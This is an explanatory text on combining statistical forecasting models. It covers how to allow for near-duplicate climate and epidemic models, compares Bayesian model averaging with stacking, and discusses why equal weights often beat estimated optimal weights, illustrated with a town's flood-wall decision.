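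To encourage different kinds of models, Dudley and Eisenberg propose that hubs publish how much each model improves the ensemble, along with the error correlations, and that modellers train their models to avoid the ensemble's mistakes. A model can be worse than the ensemble and still improve it. If the ensemble's errors have standard deviation *S* and a new unbiased model's errors have standard deviation *t*, adding the model with a small weight reduces the ensemble's error whenever the correlation between their errors is below *S*/*t*. (The section on weighting by past performance discusses how large the weight should be.) With the scores above, a new model of median accuracy would help if its errors' correlation with the ensemble's were below 0.66/0.87, or about 0.76.

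Dudley and Eisenberg would still require each model to beat the baseline. A model that failed this test with a score of 1.10 would still help if its correlation were below 0.60, but the hub would then be relying entirely on its estimate of the correlation, so the requirement is a sensible precaution.

### Family trees of climate models

Climate scientists have few past forecasts of long-term change to score, so they have looked for dependence between models in their outputs and code. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models by how similarly temperature or rainfall varied in their simulations. The groups largely matched the models' histories. Models were strongly alike if they came from the same institution, used versions of the same atmospheric component, or were successive versions of one model.

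In *Climate Model Code Genealogy and its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023) used published descriptions to trace the code ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP, and identified 12 main families. A summary of their work by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024) counts 14 families. According to that summary, the three largest make up about 70% of the models in CMIP6, the latest generation in the study, up from 52% in CMIP5, the generation before.

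An analyst can correct for this by giving each family the same total weight and dividing it among the members. Kuma and colleagues tested the effect on *climate sensitivity*, roughly how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Family weighting lowered the CMIP6 average by about 0.25°C and hardly changed the CMIP5 average, so some of the increase in average sensitivity from CMIP5 to CMIP6 came from large families having more members in the ensemble. This partly explains an increase that had led some people to ask whether the science had changed, but it does not show that the lower average is closer to the truth.

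Models in one family do not always behave alike. The six CMIP6 models descended from the UK Hadley Centre's atmosphere model have similar cloud effects and above-average sensitivity. But in the two largest families, with 17 and 14 models, sensitivities are spread widely around the average of the whole ensemble, partly because each centre tunes the parameters of a shared component to suit the rest of its own model. Treating all 17 models in the largest family as copies of one model would ignore real differences.

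Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, measure how closely two models are related by asking whether knowing one model's output helps a researcher predict the other's. Among 25 older simulations, they found nine pairs that each came from a single institution. A researcher trying to pick out a particular model from 24 unlabelled sets of output has about a 4% chance of guessing correctly. A researcher who also sees the output of the paired model, and favours candidates similar to it, gives the correct one a probability of about 9%.

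They also found that the best guess at a model's output lay about 40% of the way from the ensemble average to the output of the model's sibling. If this fraction is *a*, giving each of the two siblings a weight of 1/(1 + *a*) stops the pair from pulling the average towards itself. Each sibling gets a weight of about 0.7 when *a* is 0.4, compared with 0.5 for exact copies (*a* = 1) and 1 for unrelated models (*a* = 0).

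Adding near-copies to an ensemble reduces its precision only slightly. In another example from Annan and Hargreaves, an ensemble of 15 independent models gains near-copies of 8 of them, which gives each of those 8 models 1.4 times the weight of each of the other 7. The effective number of models falls only from 15 to 14.6. The larger danger is that big families of similar models that lean in one direction move the average, as in Kuma and colleagues' results.

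### Shared ancestry and shared error

Gavin distinguishes two problems that are both often called "dependence". Two models may agree because they are nearly identical, or because they share a false assumption about the world even though they were developed entirely separately. Removing near-copies addresses only the first problem. The Pacific trends are probably an example of the second.

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared how 24 models simulated the climate of the twentieth century and concluded that the effective number of models was much smaller than 24. They found similarities across all the models, including those from different centres.

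Annan and Hargreaves accept that the models share errors but object to how such a count treats them. They take Pennell and Reichler's figure as eight and ask what eight independent models would imply. If each were equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that all eight missed on the same side would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128. The full range of the models' climate sensitivities, 2.1°C to 4.4°C, would then have a more than 99% chance of containing the true value. The same would hold for any other quantity the models produce. Annan and Hargreaves find this hard to believe because the models share so many limitations, and the Pacific trends support their view. The effective number corrects for errors that vary from case to case, but a shared bias needs a separate allowance, such as the discrepancy term.

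Unrelated models can also agree because they are accurate. Annan and Hargreaves found unusually similar temperatures in two models, one French and one American, with no obvious connection. They would not give these models less weight, because separate teams may have reached similar results by getting something right. An analyst who automatically penalised similarity would shift weight from two accurate models to a worse one that happened to be different.

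### Recounting the flood models

Suppose the town learns that its 1% and 2% models are near-copies. Averaging within the family first gives 1.5%, and averaging this with the other model gives

(1.5 + 12) / 2 = 6.75%.

This is above the 6% threshold, so the wall is worth building. The plain average of the same three estimates was only 5%.

The result depends on how closely the two models are related, so it isn't enough for the town to know that they are related. With Annan and Hargreaves' weights, the average passes 6% only when *a* is above 0.5. At 0.4, their figure for climate models from the same institution, the average is 5.8% and the wall is still not worth building.

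The town should also find out why the two low estimates agree. If both teams used the same short rainfall record, which happened to contain no big storms, their agreement adds little evidence. If one team used river gauges and the other used old flood deposits, the agreement is real evidence and each model should keep its full weight. Averaging by family also gives the 12% model half of the total weight, which is a lot to give a model just for being different. The town should check that model carefully before spending 6 a year based on its estimate.

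### Choosing a measure of dependence

The methods used so far answer different questions, and an analyst may get a different count from each.

| Measure | What the analyst compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | Who submitted each model | Institutions exchange components, and one institution may build very different models |
| Code ancestry | Shared code and components | Records are incomplete, and tuning can make relatives behave differently |
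| Output similarity | Simulated temperature, rainfall and so on | Copying and separate success look the same |
| Help in prediction | Whether one model's output improves a guess at another's | It makes no use of observations, so it cannot detect shared error |
| Error correlation | Misses against observations | It needs a long record, includes chance variation and leaves out constant bias |

Error correlation is the measure closest to what a decision-maker needs, because it shows whether models make the same mistakes. It is the natural choice in fields like epidemiology, where forecasters can score themselves every week. Climate projections for 2080 have no errors to correlate yet. For general use, Abramowitz and colleagues recommend a simpler rule of taking one model from each institution, except that analysts should remove near-copies submitted by different institutions and keep clearly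 distinct models from the same one. In earlier studies, the rule gave results reasonably close to those of more detailed methods, but it may work less well in future as institutions increasingly develop components together.

The number of independent models in an ensemble depends on the question. Two climate models that share an ocean component but represent clouds differently may be near-copies for a question about the ocean and still provide separate evidence about clouds. Abramowitz and colleagues describe a method for choosing the best subset of models. It chose different models for different variables, and even for different sets of temperature observations. Analysts should therefore measure how much models depend on each other by comparing their results for the quantity that matters to the decision, or for something with a known physical link to it.

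### When the correlations change

Even a good measurement of error correlations describes only the period it came from. Dudley and Eisenberg acknowledge that these correlations shift over time, and their results include a sign of it. One model's errors were positively correlated with a second model's and negatively correlated with a third's, although the second and third models' errors were strongly correlated with each other. This can happen because each pair of models overlapped in a different period. Dudley and Eisenberg suggest recalculating the correlations over a moving window of recent weeks, but such a window is slow to reflect a sudden change.

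Late reactions do the most harm at turning points. In quiet weeks, the models' errors may be small and mostly unrelated. When a new variant arrives, models that extend recent trends will all forecast too few cases. Suppose the correlation among 28 models is 0.3 in quiet weeks and jumps to 0.9 at a turning point. The effective number of models falls from 3.1 to 1.1. An analyst who still used the quiet-week figure would make the forecast interval about 40% too narrow, even if no model had become less accurate. A 95% interval would then contain the outcome only about 76% of the time.

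Climate modellers develop and tune their models against the same observations of the present climate, so two models can simulate today's climate similarly and still have very different climate sensitivities, as Abramowitz and colleagues point out. An analyst who removed one of them as a duplicate would lose a separate estimate of future warming. An analyst could also make the opposite mistake and count two models as independent because they simulate today's climate differently, even though both may leave out the same process, which becomes important only in a warmer world.

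## Weighting models by Bayes' rule

Even after allowing for near-copies, the town has to decide how much to trust each model. If it has records of past floods, it can give more weight to the models that fit those records better. *Bayesian model averaging* (BMA) does this with Bayes' rule. Each model's weight is the probability that the model is true, given the data, and the combined prediction is the weighted average of the models' predictions.

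### How BMA sets the weights

The analyst first gives each model *M*ₖ a prior probability, often the same for all. After seeing data *y*, the analyst updates it to

p(*M*ₖ | *y*) = p(*y* | *M*ₖ) p(*M*ₖ) / Σⱼ p(*y* | *M*ⱼ) p(*M*ⱼ),

and the combined prediction for a new outcome *ỹ* is

p(*ỹ* | *y*) = Σₖ p(*M*ₖ | *y*) p(*ỹ* | *M*ₖ, *y*).

The data enter the weights only through p(*y* | *M*ₖ), the *marginal likelihood*, which is the probability the model gave to the observed data before seeing them. If the model has unknown parameters *θ*, each value of *θ* gives the data a different probability, and the marginal likelihood is their average over the prior distribution of *θ*:

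p(*y* | *M*ₖ) = ∫ p(*y* | *θ*, *M*ₖ) p(*θ* | *M*ₖ) d*θ*.

Suppose the town starts with equal trust in its three models and has 40 years of records with two floods. A model with a yearly flood chance of *p* gives this record a probability proportional to *p*²(1 − *p*)³⁸. The 2% model gets 51% of the weight, the 12% model gets 31%, and the 1% model gets the rest. The weighted average is 4.9%, below the 6% threshold, so the town does not build the wall. If the record had three floods instead of two, the 12% model would get 77% of the weight, the average would be 9.7%, and the town would build the wall.

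These models have no unknown parameters. When models do have them, the weights can depend heavily on the priors for those parameters. Suppose the data put a parameter between −1 and 1. Bell-shaped priors with standard deviations of 10 and 1,000 are both nearly flat over that range, so the choice between them hardly affects the estimate. But Yao and colleagues point out that the wider prior makes the model's marginal likelihood about 100 times smaller, because it spreads more of its probability over values that the data rule out. An arbitrary choice of prior can therefore remove nearly all of a model's weight while barely changing its forecasts.

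### What the weights mean

BMA has strong guarantees in the M-closed case, where one of the models is true. As data accumulate, the true model's probability approaches 1. BMA's predictions are also the best possible when averaged over true models and parameters drawn from the analyst's own priors.

In the M-open case, the weight still ends up on the single model closest to the truth. This is the model with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of log(true probability / model's probability) over the outcomes that the real process produces. The closest model may still be a poor one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review of automated research, warns that a high posterior probability does not show that a model is adequate.

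BMA behaves this way because its formula treats one model as the source of all the data. Weights of 50% each mean that the analyst cannot tell which of two models produced the data, not that an equal mixture of the two describes the data well. With more data, the weight on the model closer to the truth usually moves to 1, even if a mixture would predict much better. According to *Bayesian Ensembling* (2025), BMA's predictions can be arbitrarily worse than those from some other set of weights. When the analyst updates the weights one observation at a time, a computer may also round a model's tiny weight down to zero, and no later data can then raise it.

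### A fair coin and two wrong models

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, demonstrate the problem with a fair coin. One model gives heads a probability of 0.4 and the other gives it 0.6. Both are wrong by the same amount, and each starts with a probability of one half. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 model by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so

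odds for the 0.6 model = 1.5^(heads − tails).

Suppose a fair coin gives 510 heads and 490 tails in 1,000 tosses, an ordinary result. The odds in favor of the 0.6 model are then 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325 to 1, which gives it a probability of 0.9997. BMA therefore forecasts heads with a probability of almost exactly 0.6. An equal mixture of the models would forecast 0.5, the coin's true probability. Forecasting 0.5 on every toss would have given the observed sequence a probability about 13 million times higher than the 0.6 model did.

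More tosses make the problem worse. The probability of the 0.6 model stays between 0.01 and 0.99 only if the number of heads is within 5 of half the tosses. The gap between heads and tails typically grows with the square root of the number of tosses, so a balance this close becomes rarer. Yang and Zhu calculate that it happens in 27% of datasets with 1,000 tosses but only 0.9% of those with a million. In nearly all large datasets, BMA gives one of the models a probability of at least 0.99, and chance determines which.

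Exact ties between wrong models are unusual, so Yang and Zhu also compared a 0.42 model with the 0.6 model. The 0.42 model is closer to the truth, and Bayes' rule favors it in the long run. But with 1,000 tosses, the 0.6 model gets a probability above 0.99 in 14.8% of datasets. This happens in more than 1% of datasets for any number of tosses from 36 to 11,611.

The coin example was meant to explain a puzzle in biology, where Bayesian programs often report near-certainty about evolutionary trees that other analyses contradict. In one of Yang and Zhu's simulations, the assumed model of mutation was wrong but the true tree was still slightly better than its rivals. With DNA sequences of 10,000 sites, a false tree got a probability above 99% in about 17% of datasets.

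Defenders of BMA can blame the analyst for leaving the fair coin off the list, a view Yang and Zhu take seriously. A simple check would catch the mistake. If the 0.6 model were true, 1,000 tosses should give about 600 heads, and 510 is nearly six standard deviations below that. The 0.4 model fits even worse. Analysts should run such checks before they trust the weights, because BMA only compares the models with each other. But a check that rejects every model does not supply a better one, and the agency may still need a forecast.

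### Nine models of one economy

Central banks use large models of how households, firms and policy interact, and economists commonly compare them by their Bayesian probabilities. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) re-examined a well-known comparison of nine such models: a base version and eight variants that fixed some of its parameters. One variant had a probability of 0.99 and the base model 0.01.

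They then made 1,000 datasets by resampling blocks of consecutive observations from the original, and recalculated the probabilities for each. A model got more than 0.99 in only 35% of the datasets, and the winner varied among five models. The economists who made the original comparison used the base model for the rest of their paper, so they seem not to have taken the 0.99 seriously either.

To find out why the probabilities swing so much, Oelrich and colleagues worked out how the log of the odds between two models varies from one dataset to another. For two regression models with equal prior probabilities that assume the same amount of noise, the variance is

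*RD* + *R*²*F*/2.

*D* is the squared distance between the two models' best approximations of the truth, divided by the noise variance assumed in the models. *F* is roughly the number of adjustable parts that the models do not share. *R* is the real noise variance divided by the assumed one. The probabilities are therefore likely to be overconfident when the models' best approximations are far apart, when the models are flexible in different ways, or when the assumed noise variance is too low.

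Suppose *D* = 10, *F* = 4, the data favour neither model on average, and the log odds roughly follow a bell curve. If the models assume the right noise variance (*R* = 1), the variance of the log odds is 12, and one of the models gets a probability above 0.99 in about 18% of datasets. If the real noise variance is twice what they assume, the variance of the log odds is 28 and the share rises to about 39%.

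People collect different kinds of models to make the average more accurate, but BMA is most likely to put nearly all the weight on one model when the set is small and the models are very different.

### Growth regressions

Economists have used BMA to study why some countries grow faster than others. There are almost as many candidate explanations as countries, so economists treat every subset of the explanations as a separate model. They add up the probabilities of all the models that include, say, fertility to get the probability that fertility belongs in the growth equation.

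Ciccone and Jarocinski (2009), in *Determinants of Economic Growth*, repeated one such analysis, with 67 candidate variables, on successive revisions of the same income data for 1960 to 1996. Ten variables had a probability above 50% in at least one of the two latest versions. For 8 of the 10, the probability was below 50% in the other version, and the difference was more than 40 percentage points. Between the oldest and newest versions, the probability for fertility rose from 3% to 91%, while the probability for the price of investment goods fell from 77% to 2%.

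In this method, a model's marginal likelihood is proportional to its sum of squared errors raised to the power −*N*/2, where *N* is the number of countries. With 88 countries the power is −44, so a revision that lowers a model's squared errors by 1.5% nearly doubles its weight. Among models with one variable each, the best explained 33% of the variation in growth and got a probability of 84%, while the sixth best explained 25% and got about 0.6%.

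BMA is only partly responsible for the instability. *The impact of data revisions on the robustness of growth determinants*, a reply to Ciccone and Jarocinski, attributes much of it to their set-up and reports more stable results when each revision covers the same countries. Rockey and Temple (2015) returned to the dispute with newer data and priors that treated the candidate variables less neutrally. Still, an analyst who reported 91% for fertility without trying another version of the data would have badly misled readers about how much was known.

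### Stacking

*Stacking* drops the question of which model is true and looks for the mixture that predicts best. The version that Yao and colleagues recommend has four steps:

1. Leave out one observation, fit every model to the rest, and record the probability that each model gives to the missing observation.
2. Repeat this for every observation.
3. Choose weights, none negative and together equal to 1, that maximise the *log score* of the mixture, Σᵢ log Σₖ *w*ₖ p(*y*ᵢ | *y*₋ᵢ, *M*ₖ), where *y*₋ᵢ means all the data except observation *i*.
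4. Fit every model to all the data and average their predictions with those weights.

Leaving out each observation in turn stops a flexible model from gaining weight by overfitting the data. BMA scores each model separately and converts the scores into weights, whereas stacking scores the whole mixture. Stacking can therefore give weight to a model that does well where the others do badly, even if it is worse than them overall.

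The coin models have no parameters to fit, so leaving out a toss doesn't change their predictions. If the 0.6 model has weight *w*, the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.4 + 0.2*w*. The log score is highest when this equals the observed share of heads, 0.51, which makes *w* 0.55. Another 1,000 tosses would give a slightly different share of heads, and *w* would usually be between about 0.35 and 0.65. As the number of tosses grows, *w* settles at 0.5, the weight that makes the forecast correct.

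The coin example makes stacking look better than it is, because counting heads would also have given 0.51. Likewise, for the town with two floods in 40 years, stacking gives a yearly chance of 5%, which is just the frequency in the record. Stacking is more useful when the models' forecasts change from case to case, as they do in weather or epidemics.

Yao and colleagues also tested stacking on data drawn from a bell curve centred on 3.4. The eight candidate models were bell curves of the same width centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As the data grew, BMA's weight concentrated on the model centred on 3, while stacking kept a mixture and predicted better. As they added copies of the model centred on 4, BMA gave that model more weight and BMA's forecasts got worse. Stacking's forecasts hardly changed, because identical models only divide up the weight that one of them would have had.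 Analysts who use stacking therefore have less need to count near-copies first, but stacking doesn't remove the errors that separate models share.

### When each method wins

In another of Yao and colleagues' simulations, the outcome depended on 15 variables, and each of 15 models used only one of them. Stacking predicted better than BMA and five other methods at sample sizes from 5 to 200. They then gave the first model one variable, the second two, and so on, so the last model had all 15 and was true. With large samples, almost every method put its weight on that model. BMA did not, even though it is meant for cases where one of the models is true. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the priors on the parameters.

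Clarke (2003), in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking*, found a case where BMA does better than stacking. He used three models, each with three explanatory variables that the others lacked, and varied the process that produced the data. The table gives the average squared error of the estimated coefficients with 100 observations.

| True process | BMA | Stacking |
|---|---|---|
| The first model on the list | 0.03 | 0.043 |
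| Variables from all three models | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Variables from two models, plus one that no model has | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Variables from the first model, plus two that no model has | 0.54 | 0.57 |

BMA did better when one of the models was true, and stacking did better when the truth combined parts of several models. In the last row, the missing variables acted mostly as extra noise and only one model was useful, so BMA lost little by relying on it. Clarke concluded that stacking is the more robust method in the most important settings. The two middle rows are probably the most relevant to an agency whose models are all wrong in different ways.

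Neither method can make up for a list of models that are all far from the truth. In a comment published with Yao and colleagues' paper, the statistician Merlise Clyde moved the centre of the true bell curve from 3.4 to 42. BMA then selects the model centred on 8, and stacking can do no better.

### What stacking cannot do

How well the weights work depends on which data are held out to score the models. Leaving out single observations works when the future will resemble a random draw from the past. In a time series, however, much of a missing week's value can be inferred from the weeks on either side, so the analyst should fit the models only to earlier data and score them on what came next. *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (Presicce and Banerjee, 2026) does this for satellite data and recalculates the weights as new observations arrive. If the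 analyst knows how future conditions will differ, they can also give more weight to the past cases that most resemble those conditions, but there are no such cases for the climate of 2080.

Stacking also doesn't give the probability that a model is true. In the coin example, it gives weights of 0.55 and 0.45 to two models that are certainly false, and it may give a good model zero weight because another model already predicts the same things. This matters when a decision depends on a cause. Suppose two epidemic models forecast admissions equally well but disagree about whether closing schools would reduce them. Stacking weights based on weeks when schools were open provide almost no evidence about which model is right. BMA does give each model a probability of being true, but if both models are wrong, those probabilities may be no more meaningful than the ones BMA gives in the coin example.

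Grünwald and de Heide (2018), in *Invited Discussion*, object that stacking with the log score can still fit noise in small samples. In their example, the correct prediction is always zero, but half the observations are noisy and the other half are exactly zero. They averaged 30 models, from simple to very flexible curves, on 50 observations. BMA put nearly all its weight on the most flexible models and produced wild curves. Stacking had the same fault in a milder form. Stacking needed about 80 observations to match their preferred method, and BMA needed about 120.

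This happens because a mixture of bad curves can have a good log score. Each curve may be far from zero, but together they can match the spread of the data while their average remains a poor prediction. An agency should therefore choose weights that minimise the error it cares about, such as squared error if it needs an accurate central estimate. Yao and colleagues agree that the score should depend on the use. Grünwald and de Heide admit that their test may be biased, because they kept only the simulated datasets on which the stacking software reported no problems.

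Their preferred method keeps Bayes' rule but raises each likelihood to a power below 1, chosen from the data, so that every observation counts for less. With a power of 0.1, the coin's odds of 3,325 to 1 become 2.25 to 1, and the 0.6 model's probability falls to 69%. A fixed power would only delay the problem, because the gap between the number of heads and the number of tails keeps growing with more tosses.

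### Newer methods

Much recent work is on making stacking more stable when data are scarce. Wadsworth and Niemi (2025), in *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior*, put a prior on the weights, which can pull them towards equality until the data support unequal weights. On US flu forecasts for the 2023–24 season, their ensembles often beat those that used model averaging or equal weights.

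Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, scores the mixture on all the data and penalises each model for its "optimism", which is how much better it predicts the data it was fitted to than new data. This method had the best log score on 9 of 12 datasets, but its average score was only slightly better than stacking's (0.337 against 0.341, where lower is better). On the two smallest datasets, with fewer than 100 observations each, stacking also lost to a method that weights models by their separate scores, as BMA does. On the largest, with about 30,000 observations, stacking beat both methods.

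Spreading weight more evenly across models does not always improve forecasts. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared BMA with stacking on models of disaster losses that a language model had written. With only 20 observations, BMA gave a single model at least 0.998 of the weight. Stacking used two or three models and predicted about equally well, but its weights at least did not suggest that the data supported only one model.

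### Replacing the list with a family

Yao and colleagues would prefer, where possible, to build one larger model that contains the listed models as special cases, rather than weight them. They call this *continuous model expansion*. For the coin, the analyst would allow the probability of heads to be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely at first. After 510 heads in 1,000 tosses, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of 0.51 and a 95% interval from about 0.48 to 0.54, which contains the true value. Oelrich and colleagues' formula helps explain why this works better. Every possible value has close neighbours that give almost the same predictions, so a small change in the data moves the estimate only slightly.

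It is hard to do the same with the models that agencies usually combine, because someone would have to write and fit a single model that includes both versions of every disputed mechanism. For climate models from different centres, that would mean rewriting the code and running the new model many times, when each run takes a great deal of computing. An epidemic hub may have only the teams' forecasts to work with.

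A continuous family can also be wrong. If a bell curve of fixed width is too narrow for the data, Bayes' rule settles on one centre and the forecast stays too narrow. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) extends the idea behind stacking to this case. Its method settles on the mixture of parameter values that predicts best, so it can keep several centres and widen the forecast. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) derives an approximation that lets analysts compute the mixture with a much wider range of standard algorithms.

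Statisticians still lack a theory that covers both lists of separate models and continuous families of models. In a blog post about *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Andrew Gelman, one of Yao's co-authors, wrote that stacking seems to work much better than BMA for separate models, while ordinary Bayesian methods usually work well for continuous parameters. But an analyst can embed any list of models in a continuous family, or divide a family into a list, so the choice between the two methods may depend only on how the analyst set up the problem.

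## Weighting models equally or by past performance

BMA and stacking both set their weights from past data. Surprisingly, in economic forecasting, weights set this way often do no better than equal weights. Bates and Granger, who published a formula for the optimal weights in 1969, noticed that simple averages often did better than weights estimated from data. Economists call this the *forecast combination puzzle*. Most practitioners use the simple average. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, say that people rarely favour optimal weights in practice, and that Consensus Economics, a company that sells combined forecasts, appears to use simple averages.

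### The optimal weights

If the models are unbiased, the best weights depend only on the variances and covariances of their errors. The matrix *C* contains these, with the variances on the diagonal. For weights *w* that add up to 1, the error of the combined forecast has variance *w*′*Cw*.

To minimise this, imagine moving a little weight from one model to another. The move helps whenever the second model's error has a lower covariance with the combined error than the first model's does. At the best weights no move helps, so every model's error must have the same covariance with the combined error. In matrix form, *Cw* is a multiple of **1**, the vector of ones, which gives

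*w* = *C*⁻¹**1** / (**1**′*C*⁻¹**1**),

and the variance of the combined error is then 1 / (**1**′*C*⁻¹**1**).

Suppose three unbiased models each have an error variance of 1. The first two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, and the third's are uncorrelated with both. With equal weights, the variance of the combined error is (3 + 2 × 0.9)/9 = 0.533. The optimal weights, which minimize this variance, are *a* for each of the first two models and 1 − 2*a* for the third. At the minimum, every model's error has the same covariance with the combined error, so 1.9*a* = 1 − 2*a*. This makes *a* 0.256 and the third model's weight 0.487. The variance is also 0.487, about 9% lower than with equal weights.

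An analyst who wrongly assumed the three models were independent would also choose equal weights, but would report a variance of 1/3. The wrong weights raise the true variance by only 0.046, while the reported variance is too low by 0.2. In this example, knowing the correlation improves the estimate of uncertainty much more than it improves accuracy.

### Errors in the weights

In practice nobody knows *C*, and the analyst has to estimate it from past errors. Smith and Wallis argued in 2009 that mistakes in this step explain the puzzle, and Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, supplied the theory. With two forecasts *y*₁ and *y*₂, the combined forecast is *wy*₁ + (1 − *w*)*y*₂, so an error of 0.1 in *w* moves it by a tenth of the difference between the two. If the estimated weight is independent of the forecasts, this adds

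variance of *w* × variance of (*y*₁ − *y*₂)

to the variance of the combination. If the analyst estimates the weight from the same data as the forecasts, the combination can also be biased, even though neither forecast is. Equal weights have no such error. The estimated "optimal" combination can therefore be worse than the plain average, and even worse than one of the original forecasts.

According to Elliott and Liao, estimating weights for *m* forecasts from *T* past cases raises the expected squared error by a fraction of about (*m* − 1)/*T*, even under the best conditions. In the three-model example, this adds 0.487 × 2/*T* to the error, while the possible gain from weighting is 0.046. The analyst therefore needs about 21 past cases for the gain to offset the added error.

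The town's three flood models have much the same structure. Suppose the errors in their estimates have equal variance, and only the errors of the 1% and 2% models have a correlation, *r*. The optimal weights then take the same form as Annan and Hargreaves' weights for related models, with *r* in place of *a*, so the wall is again worth building only when *r* is above 0.5. If the true correlation were 0.6 and the town could estimate it from 40 past cases, its estimate would be below 0.5 about one time in five, and it would wrongly leave the wall unbuilt.

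The optimal weights can also be negative. With two models, this happens when the correlation between their errors is higher than the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. If one model's typical error is twice the other's and the correlation is 0.6, the worse model gets a weight of about −0.08. The formula subtracts a little of the worse forecast to cancel the error the two share. The negative weight is correct if the correlation really is 0.6, but a small error in estimating the correlation could change the weight's sign.

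Smith and Wallis advised analysts who still want to estimate weights to ignore the covariances and weight each model by the inverse of its mean squared error. This leaves far fewer numbers to estimate. But it doesn't account for models that are near-copies of each other, and in the three-model example it gives equal weights again.

*The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a neural network on artificial series that each mix two standard forecasting models in a known proportion. The network then estimates the weights for a new series directly, without first fitting the two models. How much this helps will depend on how closely real series resemble the artificial ones.

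### Small gains

Estimating a few weights is an ordinary regression problem, and regression usually works well, so estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the possible gain from better weights is small. Elliott (2011), in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, gave one reason why the possible gain is often small. Every economic outcome includes a shock that no forecaster could have foreseen, and it enters all their errors equally. No choice of weights can reduce this shock, so the optimal weights do not depend on its size. But the larger the shock, the smaller the proportional gain from using the optimal weights.

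If every model in the three-model example also missed a common shock of variance 1, the combined forecast's error variance would be 1.533 with equal weights and 1.487 with optimal ones. Optimal weights would then reduce the variance by about 3%, and the analyst would need about 64 past cases, or 16 years of quarterly data, for estimated weights to do as well as equal ones.

Elliott showed the same effect in a simulation of three models. One model's own errors had variance 1 and the other two had variance 5, so the optimal weights were 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. When the common shock had a standard deviation of 1, the plain average had a 26% larger squared error than the average with estimated optimal weights. At a standard deviation of 3 the difference was 2%, and from 4 upwards the plain average was slightly better. Even at 4, a statistical test rejected equal weights in 36% of the samples,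 so an analyst can have good evidence that the optimal weights are unequal and still get a larger error by estimating them.

Elliott and Liao compared the plain average with estimated optimal weights, using predictions of US economic growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1968 and 2019. They formed 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had all predicted more than 40 of the same quarters. On new data, the plain average beat the estimated optimal weights in about half of the groups. The forecasters were about equally accurate, and their errors were positively correlated even after a rough correction for common shocks.

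They then generated random sets of correlations with these features and calculated the gain from perfectly known weights, which was nearly always below 5%. With seven forecasts and 100 past cases, the loss from having to estimate the weights was about 6%, more than almost all of the gains. With 200 cases, the loss was still larger than 90% of the gains.

### When unequal weights pay

Unequal weights help when some models are much worse than the rest, or when many of them are near-copies. Under Elliott and Liao's restrictions, the worst case for the plain average is a set in which a few forecasts have unrelated errors and the others nearly duplicate one another. The best weights then come from dropping the near-copies and averaging the rest. Elliott and Liao therefore tested a method that tries averages of different subsets and keeps the one with the best record. The table gives the mean squared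 errors for eight forecasts with 100 past cases.

| Method | Six of eight forecasts are redundant | One of eight is redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weights, if known | 1.50 | 1.14 |
| Plain average | 1.74 | 1.16 |
| Estimated optimal weights | 1.61 | 1.23 |
| Average of the best subset | 1.53 | 1.21 |

Choosing a subset recovers nearly all of the possible gain when most of the forecasts are redundant, but if only one is redundant, both methods that learn from the data do worse than the plain average. An analyst who can recognise near-copies from their code or history, as with the model families of climate science, can remove them without searching for a subset.

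The case for equal weights also applies to whole probability distributions, not just single numbers. According to *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), an analyst who is unsure can plausibly assume by default that all the forecasts will do equally well, and the best fixed weights are then those that maximise the expected disagreement among them. In the three-model example, that rule would still favour the third model, because it disagrees most with the others.

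### Weighting epidemic forecasts

Epidemic forecasting hubs are well suited to weighting by past performance because they have many models and new scores every week. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, using forecasts for 32 countries from March 2021 to March 2022. They weighted each model by the inverse of its past score, so a model with half the error got twice the weight, and combined the forecasts with either a mean or a median. The table gives each ensemble's error relative to a baseline that assumes no change, so lower is better.

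| Forecast | Weighted mean | Plain mean | Weighted median | Plain median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, 1 week ahead | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Cases, 4 weeks ahead | 1.07 | 1.12 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Deaths, 1 week ahead | 0.65 | 1.81 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Deaths, 4 weeks ahead | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Weighting made a big difference only for the mean of the death forecasts, where it cut the one-week error from 1.81 to 0.65. A few extreme forecasts can distort a mean, and the weights reduced their influence. The median also limits their influence, and it requires no record of past performance. The unweighted median was at least as good as the weighted one for both cases and deaths at every horizon from one to four weeks.

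US results favor weighting slightly more. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) recomputed ensemble forecasts for three flu seasons, weighting each model by its performance over the previous two, four or six weeks. At least one of the six weighted ensembles beat the plain median in every season, but the best one kept changing. For national forecasts, the four-week median did best in 2022–23, when its error was 3% below the plain median's. The next season its error was 11% above the plain median's, and the six-week median did best, at 9% below. In 2024–25 the six-week median's error was 8% above the plain median's. A health agency that adopted the previous season's best ensemble would have done worse than the plain median both times.

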